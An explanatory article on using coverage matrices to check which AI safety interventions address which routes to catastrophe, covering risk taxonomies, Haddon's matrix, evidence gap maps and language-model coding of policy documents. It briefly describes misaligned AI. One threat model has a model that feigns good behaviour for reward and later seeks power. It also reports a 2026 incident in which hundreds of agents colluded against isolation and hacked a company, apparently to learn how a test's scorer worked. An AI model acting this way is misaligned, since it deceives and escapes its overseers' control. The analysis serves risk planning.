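# Coverage matrices in AI safety planning: which interventions address which routes to catastrophe

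## What a coverage matrix is and what planners use it for

A coverage matrix is a table for checking a safety plan against a list of dangers. In AI safety, each row is a route, or causal path, by which AI could lead to a catastrophe. Each column is an intervention, meaning a research agenda, policy or defence intended to make some route less likely or less harmful. A mark in a cell means that the column's intervention addresses the row's route. Researchers and funders use these tables to look for dangers that few people are working on.

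"Catastrophe" has a fairly loose meaning here. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, define a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A coup could therefore qualify even if few people died.

### A three-by-three example

A coverage matrix might have three rows, each for a different route to catastrophe. In the first, someone uses an AI system to help create a pathogen and starts a pandemic. In the second, a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, takes power from humans. In the third, a small group, perhaps the leaders of an AI company, uses AI to seize power for itself.

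Three interventions serve as examples. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Checks on who controls a lab's models are rules and audits that stop any one person or faction from secretly directing the models, for instance by requiring several people to approve a sensitive use.

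| Route | DNA synthesis screening | Alignment research | Checks on who controls a lab's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | – | – |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | – | Yes | Partly |
| Seizure of power by a small group | – | – | Yes |

The pandemic row has a mark for screening DNA orders because an attacker who has a pathogen design still needs physical DNA, and ordering it is one of the easier ways to get it. The row has no mark for checks on control because the attacker here is an outsider with ordinary access to a model.

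The blank under alignment research is easier to dispute. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. It puts power-seeking, dishonesty and hazardous goals under alignment, and malicious uses of AI under a separate heading, "systemic safety". Under that division, a model with no bad goals of its own could still help a terrorist who asked it to. A planner who counts training models to refuse such requests as alignment research would enter "partly" rather than leave the cell blank.

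In the takeover row, alignment research gets the obvious mark. Screening stays blank because a hostile AI system, though it might conceivably order DNA too, would have many other ways to gain power. The "partly" under checks on control comes from an argument in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a piece on how a small group could use AI to seize power. One commenter thought that a human attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. If so, preventing the attempt would also remove one opportunity for AI takeover. The argument has no data behind it, which is a good reason to go no higher than "partly".

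Checks on control are aimed at the last row, while screening does not address it. Alignment research also gets a blank, because a group of plotters needs a system that faithfully does what its operators want. In the same discussion, a commenter observed that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person power, onlookers might conclude that alignment was working.

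Even the "yes" in this row depends on what the checks turn out to be. Another commenter on *AI-enabled coups* described, only as food for thought, a cynical scenario in which leaders "mitigate" the risk of a coup by installing their own allies to supervise the labs. That intervention would fit the column heading, but it shouldn't get a mark in the matrix.

### Why separate routes call for a table

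A coverage matrix is useful when there are many separate routes to catastrophe, because an intervention that blocks one of them leaves the others open. If every route depended on the same step, planners could concentrate on preventing that step and wouldn't need a matrix.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three routes has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that none affects the others. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If alignment research succeeded completely and reduced the chance of takeover to zero, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. That would remove a little under a third of the total risk, and further spending on alignment would not reduce the rest.

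The number of separate routes is a matter of judgement, but the usual classifications suggest more than one. Koessler and Schuett sort catastrophic risks into misuse, where people intend harm; accidents, where they do not; and structural risks, which arise from interactions between economic, political and social forces. The example above has two misuse rows and one accident row but no structural row, so it would mislead anyone who took it as complete.

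### Three questions planners ask

Planners usually want to know which routes have no defence, which have only one, and which interventions serve several routes at once.

Every row in the example has at least one mark, so the answer to the first question appears to be "none". But that answer depends on the list of rows being complete. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a hazard they call enfeeblement, in which people delegate so many important functions to machines that human know-how erodes and humanity can no longer govern itself. A fourth row for enfeeblement would be blank in all three columns, because screening is irrelevant to it, well-aligned systems could cause it by being useful, and it could happen without any faction seizing power.

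Two rows, the pandemic and the seizure of power, have exactly one mark each. Engineers would call the defence in each row a single point of failure, because there is no other protection if it fails. The standard remedy is defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide defences against the worst catastrophes into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from reaching global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for example because some people live in isolation or have years of stored food. They conclude that splitting a budget among all three layers is usually best.

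All the columns in the example list preventive measures. If screening fails, the plan includes nothing to limit the harm once people are infected. Adding columns for early outbreak detection and food stores would give the pandemic row two later lines of defence.

Checks on control are the only candidate for an intervention that serves several routes, with one full mark and one partial mark in their column. Such columns appeal to funders because a single grant can lower more than one risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly point out that restricting access to dangerous information may prevent many different attacks by malicious groups, whichever system the groups meant to target. They see finding measures that reduce whole clusters of risks as one use of classifying risks.

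### Haddon's injury matrix

Planners in other fields drew grids like this long before anyone applied them to AI. William Haddon, an American physician who became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, devised one for preventing injuries. SafetyLit, an injury-research service, dates it to 1970.

The rows of the Haddon matrix are the phases of an accident: before, during and after. The columns are the things involved: the human, the vehicle (or whatever else delivers the damaging energy) and the environment. Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, filled in a grid for a factory machine that can trap a worker's hand. In condensed form it looks like this:

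| Phase | Human | Machine | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield moving parts | Supervise better |
| Event | Avoid hiring workers who are easily injured | Shut off automatically when a worker is caught | Provide alarms for others to set off |
| Post-event | Teach workers how to respond when injured | Provide an emergency release for a trapped hand | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

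Haddon proposed asking, for each cell of such a grid, what people had already spent there and how well it had worked, what research existed and what was missing, and which measures deserved priority given their costs and effects. AI safety funders now ask similar questions.

The history in the same article suggests why a grid might help. Haddon complained that most early work on injuries looked almost exclusively for the failings of the people who set accidents off, which belong in the top left cell. Hugh De Haven, whose papers on surviving falls and crashes began to appear in 1942, looked at the impact instead. His work showed that a substantial majority of the people killed in vehicle crashes would have lived if their vehicles had protected them properly. That finding belongs in the cell for the vehicle during the event, and a planner using the grid would have had a reason to look there.

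Haddon wrote that the matrix was an aid to thinking and judgement and did not provide a formula for what to do in a specific case.

A coverage matrix also shows gaps differently from Haddon's matrix. Haddon wrote the countermeasures inside the cells, so an empty cell meant that nobody had thought of a measure for that phase and factor. A coverage matrix lists the measures along the top, so an empty cell means only that one measure does not address one route, and a gap appears as a whole row of empty cells.

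### Evidence gap maps

Development researchers use a version of the coverage matrix called an evidence gap map. It lists interventions along one side and outcomes along the other, and each cell shows the studies that have tested that intervention's effect on that outcome. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) produced its first such map in 2010, on how agricultural programmes affect health and nutrition.

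*Evidence Gap Maps* (Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method. Interventions go in the rows and outcomes in the columns, ordered along the causal chain from intermediate results to final ones, with cost-effectiveness at the end. AI safety tables often put interventions across the top instead. The maps are meant to help policymakers find existing evidence quickly and to direct scarce research money towards the gaps. 3ie, for instance, used its climate change map to inform a workshop that set priorities for a proposed funding programme.

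Evidence gap maps are still in use. *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making* (Acosta, Kang and Shisler, 2025) describes two that the Inter-American Development Bank had just released, one on policing and one on transport.

A filled cell in an evidence gap map means only that someone has studied the question. The intervention may not work, because studies that find no effect also fill the cell. A mark in a coverage matrix is a stronger claim, that the intervention bears on the route, and usually has much less evidence behind it. An empty cell in a gap map does not settle what to do. According to 3ie's *Evidence gap maps*, the maps show funders where more investment is needed but do not provide policy recommendations. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, compares them to geographic maps, which show the territory but not precisely where to go.

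### Portfolios in AI safety

In AI safety, the idea behind coverage matrices first appeared as an argument about portfolios, meaning all the projects a field or funder supports, judged together instead of one at a time. Mallah (2017) had already catalogued the field's research topics, which is roughly a list of the matrix's columns. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, asked how such research should be spread out.

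Krakovna proposed spreading safety research across different assumptions. Researchers who expect future AI systems to resemble current ones tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who don't lean towards theory or alternative designs. Researchers also disagree about whether to write a safety concept down explicitly or have the system learn it from data, and about whether advanced AI will be a single agent or an assembly of separately trained parts. Krakovna then listed assumptions that seemed reasonable but relatively neglected, such as the assumption that advanced AI will be an assembly of parts.

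On this view, a line of research is worth having if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose controversial theoretical work relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. That made the work useful to the portfolio even for people who doubted it.

A coverage matrix follows the same logic, with one large difference. Krakovna hoped that "at least some of us will be right", and a portfolio spread over assumptions can succeed if only one bet pays off. But several routes to catastrophe may be open at the same time, and a single unblocked one is enough. Diversity among researchers doesn't guarantee coverage, because ten teams with ten different theories of alignment still make up only one column of the matrix.

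Cotton-Barratt's 2017 talk, *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism*, came closer to using events as rows. It sorted futures by when transformative AI arrives, from within ten years to more than sixty years away, and recommended that most projects focus on one main scenario while doing no damage in the others. For example, announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years might help if it were true, but if AI took twenty-five years, people would have stopped listening well before then. Some cells in a matrix should therefore be negative. Cotton-Barratt also suggested thinking similarly about how much of the risk comes from accidents and how much from people abusing the technology, which is a question about routes.

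The request for an actual matrix came later, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. Someone there asked whether anybody had systematically mapped the many new AI safety organisations to failure modes such as misalignment, misuse and gradual disempowerment, to see which threats were well covered and which were not. The proposed starting point was to combine an existing catalogue of AI risks with an existing list of organisations. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, another forum post, also noted the lack of any known single overview of all the work being done.

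### What simple counting assumes

The quickest way to read a finished matrix is to count the marks in each row and treat the row with the fewest as the most neglected. This assumes that the rows matter equally and that the cells are independent.

Suppose a route would lead to catastrophe with probability *p* if nobody defended against it, and each defence fails with probability *f*. If the defences fail independently, the remaining risk for a route with *k* marks in its row is *p* × *f*ᵏ. With *p* at 10% and *f* at 50%, an undefended route carries a 10% risk, a route with one mark 5%, and a route with two marks 2.5%. When *p* and *f* are the same throughout the table, routes with fewer marks always carry more remaining risk, so counting marks ranks the routes correctly.

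Equal rows means that every route has the same *p* and would do the same harm if it came about, although one route may be many times more likely than another. Independent cells means that what happens in one cell does not affect the others, although a single cause can make several routes more likely at once, and an event that defeats one defence may also defeat another.

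## Listing the routes

A coverage matrix can only show gaps in the rows it has, and people are bad at noticing missing rows. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was left out of a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches.

To write the matrix's rows, planners can first decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe and choose one principle for dividing up the possibilities. They can then write each route as a chain of steps and check the list for overlaps and omissions.

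### Fixing the harm threshold

Published thresholds differ enormously. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the same definition as Koessler and Schuett: several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, set a far lower bar. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, it required the death or serious injury of 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. (The final text uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident" instead.)

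At the other extreme, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith counted only the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity as the catastrophe. An earlier step in his argument uses a lower threshold of a trillion dollars in damage.

The choice of threshold affects which routes the matrix lists. An attack on hospital computers that killed 200 patients would meet the early New York threshold but fall far short of Chin's. A planner can lower the threshold to include such an attack, but will then need many more rows.

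It also matters whether the threshold applies to the whole harm or only to what AI adds. Chin includes environmental damage because data centres' heavy energy use could accelerate climate change, but also cites an estimate that the 200 leading digital companies together produce 0.8% of global energy-related emissions. Climate change could plausibly kill millions of people, but it is much less clear that AI's share of it would.

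### Choosing a principle of division

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between classifying AI incidents by cause and classifying them by harm. Both are useful, but if a matrix mixes them in one set of rows, the same catastrophe can fit in more than one row. A pandemic started by a misaligned system, for example, would belong under both "engineered pandemics" and "misaligned AI".

Whether routes are divided by harm or by cause, one category can contain routes that need different interventions. A pathogen released by a terrorist and one released by a misaligned system cause the same harm, and vaccines would help in both cases, but checking the identity of an AI company's customers would hinder only the terrorist. Dividing by cause puts the terrorist in the same category as an ordinary fraudster, because both deliberately misuse a finished model, but screening DNA orders does nothing to prevent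 fraud.

A list of routes divided by technology becomes less useful as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification by technique from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

The broadest published list divides risks mainly by type of harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from other lists and sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The existing lists covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of the lists included risks from many AI systems interacting.

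That breadth makes the repository a good checklist for finding omissions. The three rows in the example, a pandemic, a takeover and a seizure of power, fall under three subdomains: weapons and mass harm, AI pursuing its own goals, and power centralisation. A planner who went through the other 21 would find "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes enfeeblement, a route the example left out.

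The subdomains work less well as a finished set of rows. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact, although experts have since estimated probabilities for the subdomains. The short descriptions seldom explain how a harm would happen, so it is hard to tell what would prevent it. One subdomain also combines malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which require very different defences.

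In AI safety, a threat model is a causal story about how a catastrophe could happen. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by researchers at DeepMind, summarises ten threat models, including Carlsmith's.

Another of the ten is by Ajeya Cotra, who imagines a company using human feedback to train a model called Alex. Alex becomes good at planning and learns that it is being trained. It then behaves well because good behaviour earns reward, and seeks power once human control weakens. Cotra assumes that AI companies race ahead, that this training method keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only the most basic precautions. Because Cotra states these assumptions, a safety planner can look for interventions that would make one of them false.

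The DeepMind researchers sorted the stories by the technical cause of the misalignment and by how it leads to catastrophe. In eight of the ten, the catastrophe comes from an AI system seeking power, and in the other two it comes from many systems interacting. All ten are about misaligned AI, so a table built from them would have no row for a pandemic started by terrorists or a coup carried out by humans.

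The ten stories don't make ten separate rows either, because some of them overlap. The researchers thought that Carlsmith's argument covered many of the others, and that Cotra's might include one by Richard Ngo. The technical causes are also disputed. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a later guide to the same material, rejects the DeepMind classification as inadequate because some of the causes needed different distinctions.

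### Writing each route as a chain

Chin's pathways come closest to what a coverage matrix needs. Chin covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control to AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, then draws the steps between them for one scenario.

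The routes in the three-row example look like this in the same format:

| Route | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | An AI tool that helps to design pathogens | An attacker releases a pathogen | Mass death |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | A very capable system with goals its developers did not intend | The system takes power from humans | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
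| Seizure of power by a small group | Capable models that obey a few people | The group takes over the state | Lasting rule without checks |

A planner can ask which step of a route each intervention would block. In Chin's biological scenario, a developer releases a design tool, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. An upstream intervention could limit what the tool can do before the attacker has it, while downstream measures could make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

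Some routes offer few places to intervene. In gradual loss of control, AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. Chin sees little to do upstream because the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, and people mostly want such AI. Most protection would have to come later, for example by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts most measures upstream, where developers would have to stop before a model became too dangerous.

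Chin also describes the six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether a human or an AI system causes it. These dimensions would make poor rows. Chin says AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian regime has a similar profile to biological weapons but a very different pathway, so hardly any intervention would cover both risks if they were put in one row.

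A chain's main weakness is that it describes only one version of a route. Chin gives one scenario per risk, assigns no probabilities, and chose the six risks partly because people commonly discuss them. A defence that blocks the chosen scenario may fail against another. Screening DNA orders, for instance, would not stop an attacker who stole a live sample from a laboratory. It helps to write at least two versions of each chain before filling in any cells.

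### Splitting and merging rows

Suppose a plan has a single row for misuse of AI, and ten interventions address it. Six, including DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles, deal only with biological attacks. Three, such as giving defenders early access to new models, deal only with cyberattacks. The tenth, identity checks on customers, helps against both. None of the ten would do much about an army that builds autonomous weapons with its own models.

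Suppose also that misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody defends against it, divided equally among the three kinds. Each defence fails half the time, independently of the others. The table then looks very different depending on whether the planner splits the row:

| Row | Interventions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| All misuse, as one row | 10 | 0.01% |
| Biological misuse | 7 | 0.03% |
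| Cyber misuse | 4 | 0.2% |
| Autonomous-weapon misuse | 0 | 3.3% |

Misuse looks like a solved problem when it is listed as one row. After the split, the estimate of total remaining risk is about 3.6%, over 350 times the single-row estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the empty row. The interventions are the same in both cases, but the single row counted every defence as stopping attacks it would not have affected.

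Splitting a route into two rows adds no information if the same interventions address both. For example, a planner could split biological misuse into attacks by religious terrorists and attacks by political ones, but the same seven interventions would cover each.

Splitting a route into several rows could distort spending. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of a fault tree more important when they saw it as two separate branches. People who divide money among categories also tend to spread it evenly. If a funder splits $30 million equally among misuse, takeover and seizure of power, misuse gets $10 million. If the table has three misuse rows instead of one, misuse gets $18 million, although the risk is the same.

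Williams and colleagues (2020) report that how options are grouped heavily influences people even when they are trying to allocate by need. A later experiment found strong effects even when participants saw both possible groupings. The evidence is weaker in other settings, and *Partition dependence in consumer choice* found no sign of the effect in adults choosing sweets from bowls. But what funders do is much closer to dividing a budget by need than to choosing sweets.

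A reasonable rule is to split a row when some intervention would cover one part but not the other, and otherwise to leave it whole. Parts with very different probabilities may also deserve separate rows.

Applying the rule can require taking sides in a dispute. One of the ten threat models, by Andrew Critch, describes automated companies that compete to produce as much as possible until they use up resources that humans need to survive. The outcome depends little on which companies or AI systems are involved. Critch thinks preventing this would take cooperation as well as alignment. Some commenters replied that such failures would no longer threaten human existence if each system were aligned with its operator. If they are right, alignment research covers Critch's route, and a planner might merge it with takeover. If Critch is right, the route needs its own row, because it would remain open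 even if alignment fully succeeded.

### Keeping outcomes apart from conditions and obstacles

A list can also go wrong by mixing different types of entry. The 24 subdomains of the MIT repository include mass harm from weapons, which is an outcome, as well as competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are conditions that make bad outcomes more likely. Lack of transparency, another subdomain, is a technical obstacle, since developers struggle to find faults in a model they can't understand. "Dangerous capabilities" are closer to what Chin calls a hazard, and could lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions.

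This is a common problem. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* compared claims from 14 sources, and some were steps in an argument while others were items in a list of safety problems.

Mixing types of row makes a table count the same danger more than once. Suppose a race between developers leads one to release a model it doesn't understand, and the model takes over. A table with rows for races, opaque models and takeover would count this catastrophe three times. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside models, would get marks for both opaque models and takeover, so it would seem to address two dangers. An empty row for races would look like an open route to catastrophe, even if other defences made takeover very unlikely.

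Something similar may have happened when the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which hosts the repository, used the subdomains to check which risks are covered in about 1,000 AI policy documents, most of them American. Governance failure and lack of transparency were among the five subdomains covered by the most documents, while power centralisation and multi-agent risks were among the five covered by the fewest. Documents about governance can be expected to discuss governance failure, and the Initiative also found that its AI classifier tended to score governance-related language too highly.

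The simplest remedy is to give rows only to outcomes. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* does something similar by separating direct sources of existential risk, such as AI that makes pathogens easier to design, from risk factors, such as conflict. In a coverage matrix, an obstacle can become a step in the chains where it matters. Conditions can go in a separate list showing which rows each one makes worse. Competition between developers, for example, worsens several routes.

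Writing out the chain helps planners tell these types apart. For geopolitical conflict, Chin describes the hazard as a destabilised environment and notes that any event could trigger the harm. A row is probably a condition if the planner can't name a particular event that would trigger the harm.

Obstacles can still have their own table. A list of only technical problems, such as the researcher davidad's list of alignment problems, avoids the fault because all its entries are of one type.

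### Testing the list against events

The last step is to try to assign each recorded incident to a row. An incident that fits no row suggests that one is missing, and an incident that fits several suggests that those rows overlap.

Researchers have already sorted large collections of incidents by the MIT subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) assembled 54,386 incidents from news reports and classified them in *RiskNet*. The subdomain that combines cyberattacks and weapons accounted for 18% of these, second to lack of capability or robustness at 20%. That total doesn't show how many of the cases involve weapons, which is another reason to split the row.

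Totals for the smaller rows are less reliable, because the model that Zhang and colleagues used was evidently worse at recognising rare subdomains. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.58 on subdomains when they pooled all the labels, but only 0.37 when they gave every subdomain equal weight. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that incidents under "Other" may be signs of risks that the categories don't yet capture, which is a good reason to keep an "other" row during the test and read what ends up there.

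Overlaps show up only if an incident can have more than one label, as Zhang and colleagues allowed. The coding rule in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) puts a risk that fits several subdomains into the most appropriate one. That keeps a database tidy but would hide the overlaps a planner is looking for.

An incident in July 2026 shows how large the overlap can be. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding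 out how the test's automated scorer worked.

The break-in fits at least four of the MIT subdomains. It is a multi-agent risk because hundreds of agents cooperated. It involves dangerous capabilities because the agents could break into a real company, and misalignment because they pursued better scores by means OpenAI did not want. It also falls under AI system security because they got around security controls.

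The subdomain for cyberattacks fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. It comes under "malicious actors and misuse", whereas OpenAI described dangerous actions "that no human directed" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Chin allows for cyberattacks by AI systems alone, but the example pathway involves a malicious human. A planner whose only cyber row described human attackers would have had no row for this incident.

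A planner who treats the four subdomains as separate dangers counts one break-in four times, while a planner who has to pick one subdomain leaves the other three rows looking empty. Describing the break-in as a chain avoids both problems. Agents with hacking skills pursued a goal that their developer did not intend, cooperated, and got past the controls on them. The four subdomains become parts of a single route, such as "attack by a group of misaligned agents", and the planner can ask which part each intervention would block.

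Some overlap will probably remain after any amount of rewriting. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative.

A list can pass this test and still be incomplete. No AI incident has come close to killing millions of people, so planners have to test their rows against much smaller events. The records are also skewed towards incidents that people notice and report. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and no more than a few percent in any year happened before deployment. The data therefore probably include few incidents from developers' own tests, like the one at Hugging Face.

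Records of near misses would be especially useful for rare catastrophes, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened.

Planners can fill some of the gap with older events that did not involve modern AI. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the American stock market before prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. No single program was responsible, so a table whose only rows were human misuse and takeover by one misaligned system would have no place for such an event.

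## Deciding what counts as coverage

Once planners have a list of routes, they have to decide what earns a mark. In the three-by-three example, alignment research got a "yes" for takeover because its purpose is to prevent takeover, although nobody has shown that it will work. A stricter planner would have left that cell blank, while a looser one might give a mark to any company whose annual report mentions the danger. Readers need to know which rule the planner used to understand the table.

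### Five meanings of a mark

A mark can have at least five meanings. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and applies each to DNA synthesis screening as a defence against an AI-assisted pandemic.

| Meaning of the mark | What the planner needs | Does screening qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the route | A document that names the danger | Yes, if a screening policy refers to pandemics |
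| Aims at the route | Evidence of what the designers intended | Yes |
| Would help if it succeeded | A plausible causal argument | Yes, because an attacker with only a design still needs DNA |
| Demonstrably helps | Results from tests or experience | Only if, for example, companies catch dangerous test orders |
| Suffices alone | Good reason to think no other path remains | No, because an attacker could steal a live sample |

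The choice matters when someone compares routes by counting marks. Suppose a route has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten documents mention it. Each document cuts the remaining risk by 2% by raising awareness, which leaves a risk of 10% × 0.98¹⁰, or about 8.2%. Another route starts with the same 10% risk and has only one mark, for a tested defence that works half the time. Its remaining risk is 5%, so it is much better protected despite having fewer marks.

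Research agendas usually belong at the level of "would help if it succeeded", and success may be unlikely. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10%, and an alignment agenda has a 25% chance of success, which would prevent 80% of takeovers. The agenda then lowers the expected risk by 20%, to 8%. A planner who assumed success would put the remaining risk at 2%.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the weakest kind of mark. The study checked whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge the 24 risks in the MIT repository. A company got a mark for recognising that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. These figures are useful evidence of what companies are willing to discuss in public, but much weaker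 evidence of protection against these risks, since a company could work on misalignment without publishing anything about it, or mention it and do nothing. Several leading developers were also missing from the sample because they were not listed on a stock exchange at the time.

Blank cells need a definition too. A blank may mean that someone looked for a connection and found none, or that nobody looked. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU. When they confirmed that a type of rule was missing, they recorded its absence as a finding. Confirming an absence takes more work than leaving a cell empty, but it means a funder doesn't have to repeat the search.

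### Interventions that make another route worse

Some interventions lower one risk and raise another. A table with only positive marks hides this, so planners need to enter a plus where an intervention makes a route less likely or less harmful, and a minus where it makes the route more likely or more harmful.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, provide a good example, although they rate overall levels of risk instead of using signs. They compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

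- Under "Light-Touch", private companies develop AI with little government intervention.
- Under a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.
- Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually do so.

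They rate each strategy on loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and "bad lock-in", where the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
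| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Plus and minus signs need a baseline, and Light-Touch is the natural one because Barnett and Scher describe it as similar to the world when they were writing. Compared with Light-Touch, a national project gets a plus for misuse, because a government that keeps its most powerful models to itself makes them harder for terrorists to obtain. It gets a minus for war, because it could start an arms race, and another for lock-in, because the people running it might seize power. The risk of losing control is high in both cases, so that cell is blank. Without minus signs, the table would show one plus and three blanks for the project, and the added risks of war and lock-in would not appear.

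The signs change with a different baseline. Compared with an Off Switch and Halt, the national project gets a minus in every column except misuse, where it gets neither a plus nor a minus.

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and other people would fill in the table differently. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour a halt, and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". The halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every column. Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch could be abused for authoritarian ends but think careful design can reduce that danger. A critic who doubted this might change the halt's lock-in rating from "Mid" to "High", which would give the halt a minus too.

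Counting pluses and minuses does not show whether an intervention is worth having, because the count leaves out the size of each effect. Suppose a national project would halve a 10% risk from misuse but raise the risk of war from 5% to 8%. The sum of the two risks would fall from 15% to 13%. If the risk of war instead started at 10% and rose to 16%, the sum would rise from 20% to 21%. The project has one plus and one minus in both cases, but it makes the world safer only in the first.

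Unlike ordinary columns, the strategies are also mutually exclusive. A funder can support both DNA screening and alignment research, but the United States can't take a light-touch approach while running a national project. A row's total should therefore never combine marks for alternative strategies.

The three-by-three example probably needs a minus sign as well. It left the cell for alignment research and seizure of power by a small group blank, on the grounds that plotters need systems that faithfully do what they want. If so, research that makes AI systems more obedient could help the plotters, and the cell should be negative. The size of the effect depends on what researchers align the systems to, because a model that obeys whoever controls it is ideal for a coup, while one that refuses illegal orders might hinder it.

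### Coding documents with a language model

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's map of AI policy needed about 24,000 cells, one for each pairing of 24 risks with about 1,000 documents. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Reading them by hand would take a very long time, so the team used a language model.

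The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. The rubric appears in Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*:

| Score | Label | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coverage | No mention of the risk |
| 2 | Minimal coverage | A brief mention, no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures |
| 3 | Good coverage | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

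A score of 3 therefore means that a document describes measures against a risk in detail. That is more than a mention, but it is little evidence of whether the measures would work. The rubric also favours length. A long paragraph of voluntary advice could get a 3, while a one-sentence law banning something outright would not fit either of the top two scores very well, because it contains a specific measure but no detailed procedures.

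*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot that, according to CSET, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers selected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it on more than 950 documents. A 2026 update brought the total to more than 1,000.

Six documents are enough to compare models on common risks but not on rare ones. The model later found misalignment in 38 of the archive's 684 federal documents and multi-agent risks in nine. If the team had drawn its six test documents at random from those 684, the chance that at least one mentioned misalignment would have been 29%, and the chance for multi-agent risks would have been 8%. So the team may have learned nothing from the pilot about how well the model recognises either risk.

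Errors also distort the rare rows most. If a model wrongly detected a risk in 3% of 684 documents, it would produce about 20 false mentions. That would hardly matter for AI system security, which the model found in 332 documents, but it would be more than half of the mentions of misalignment.

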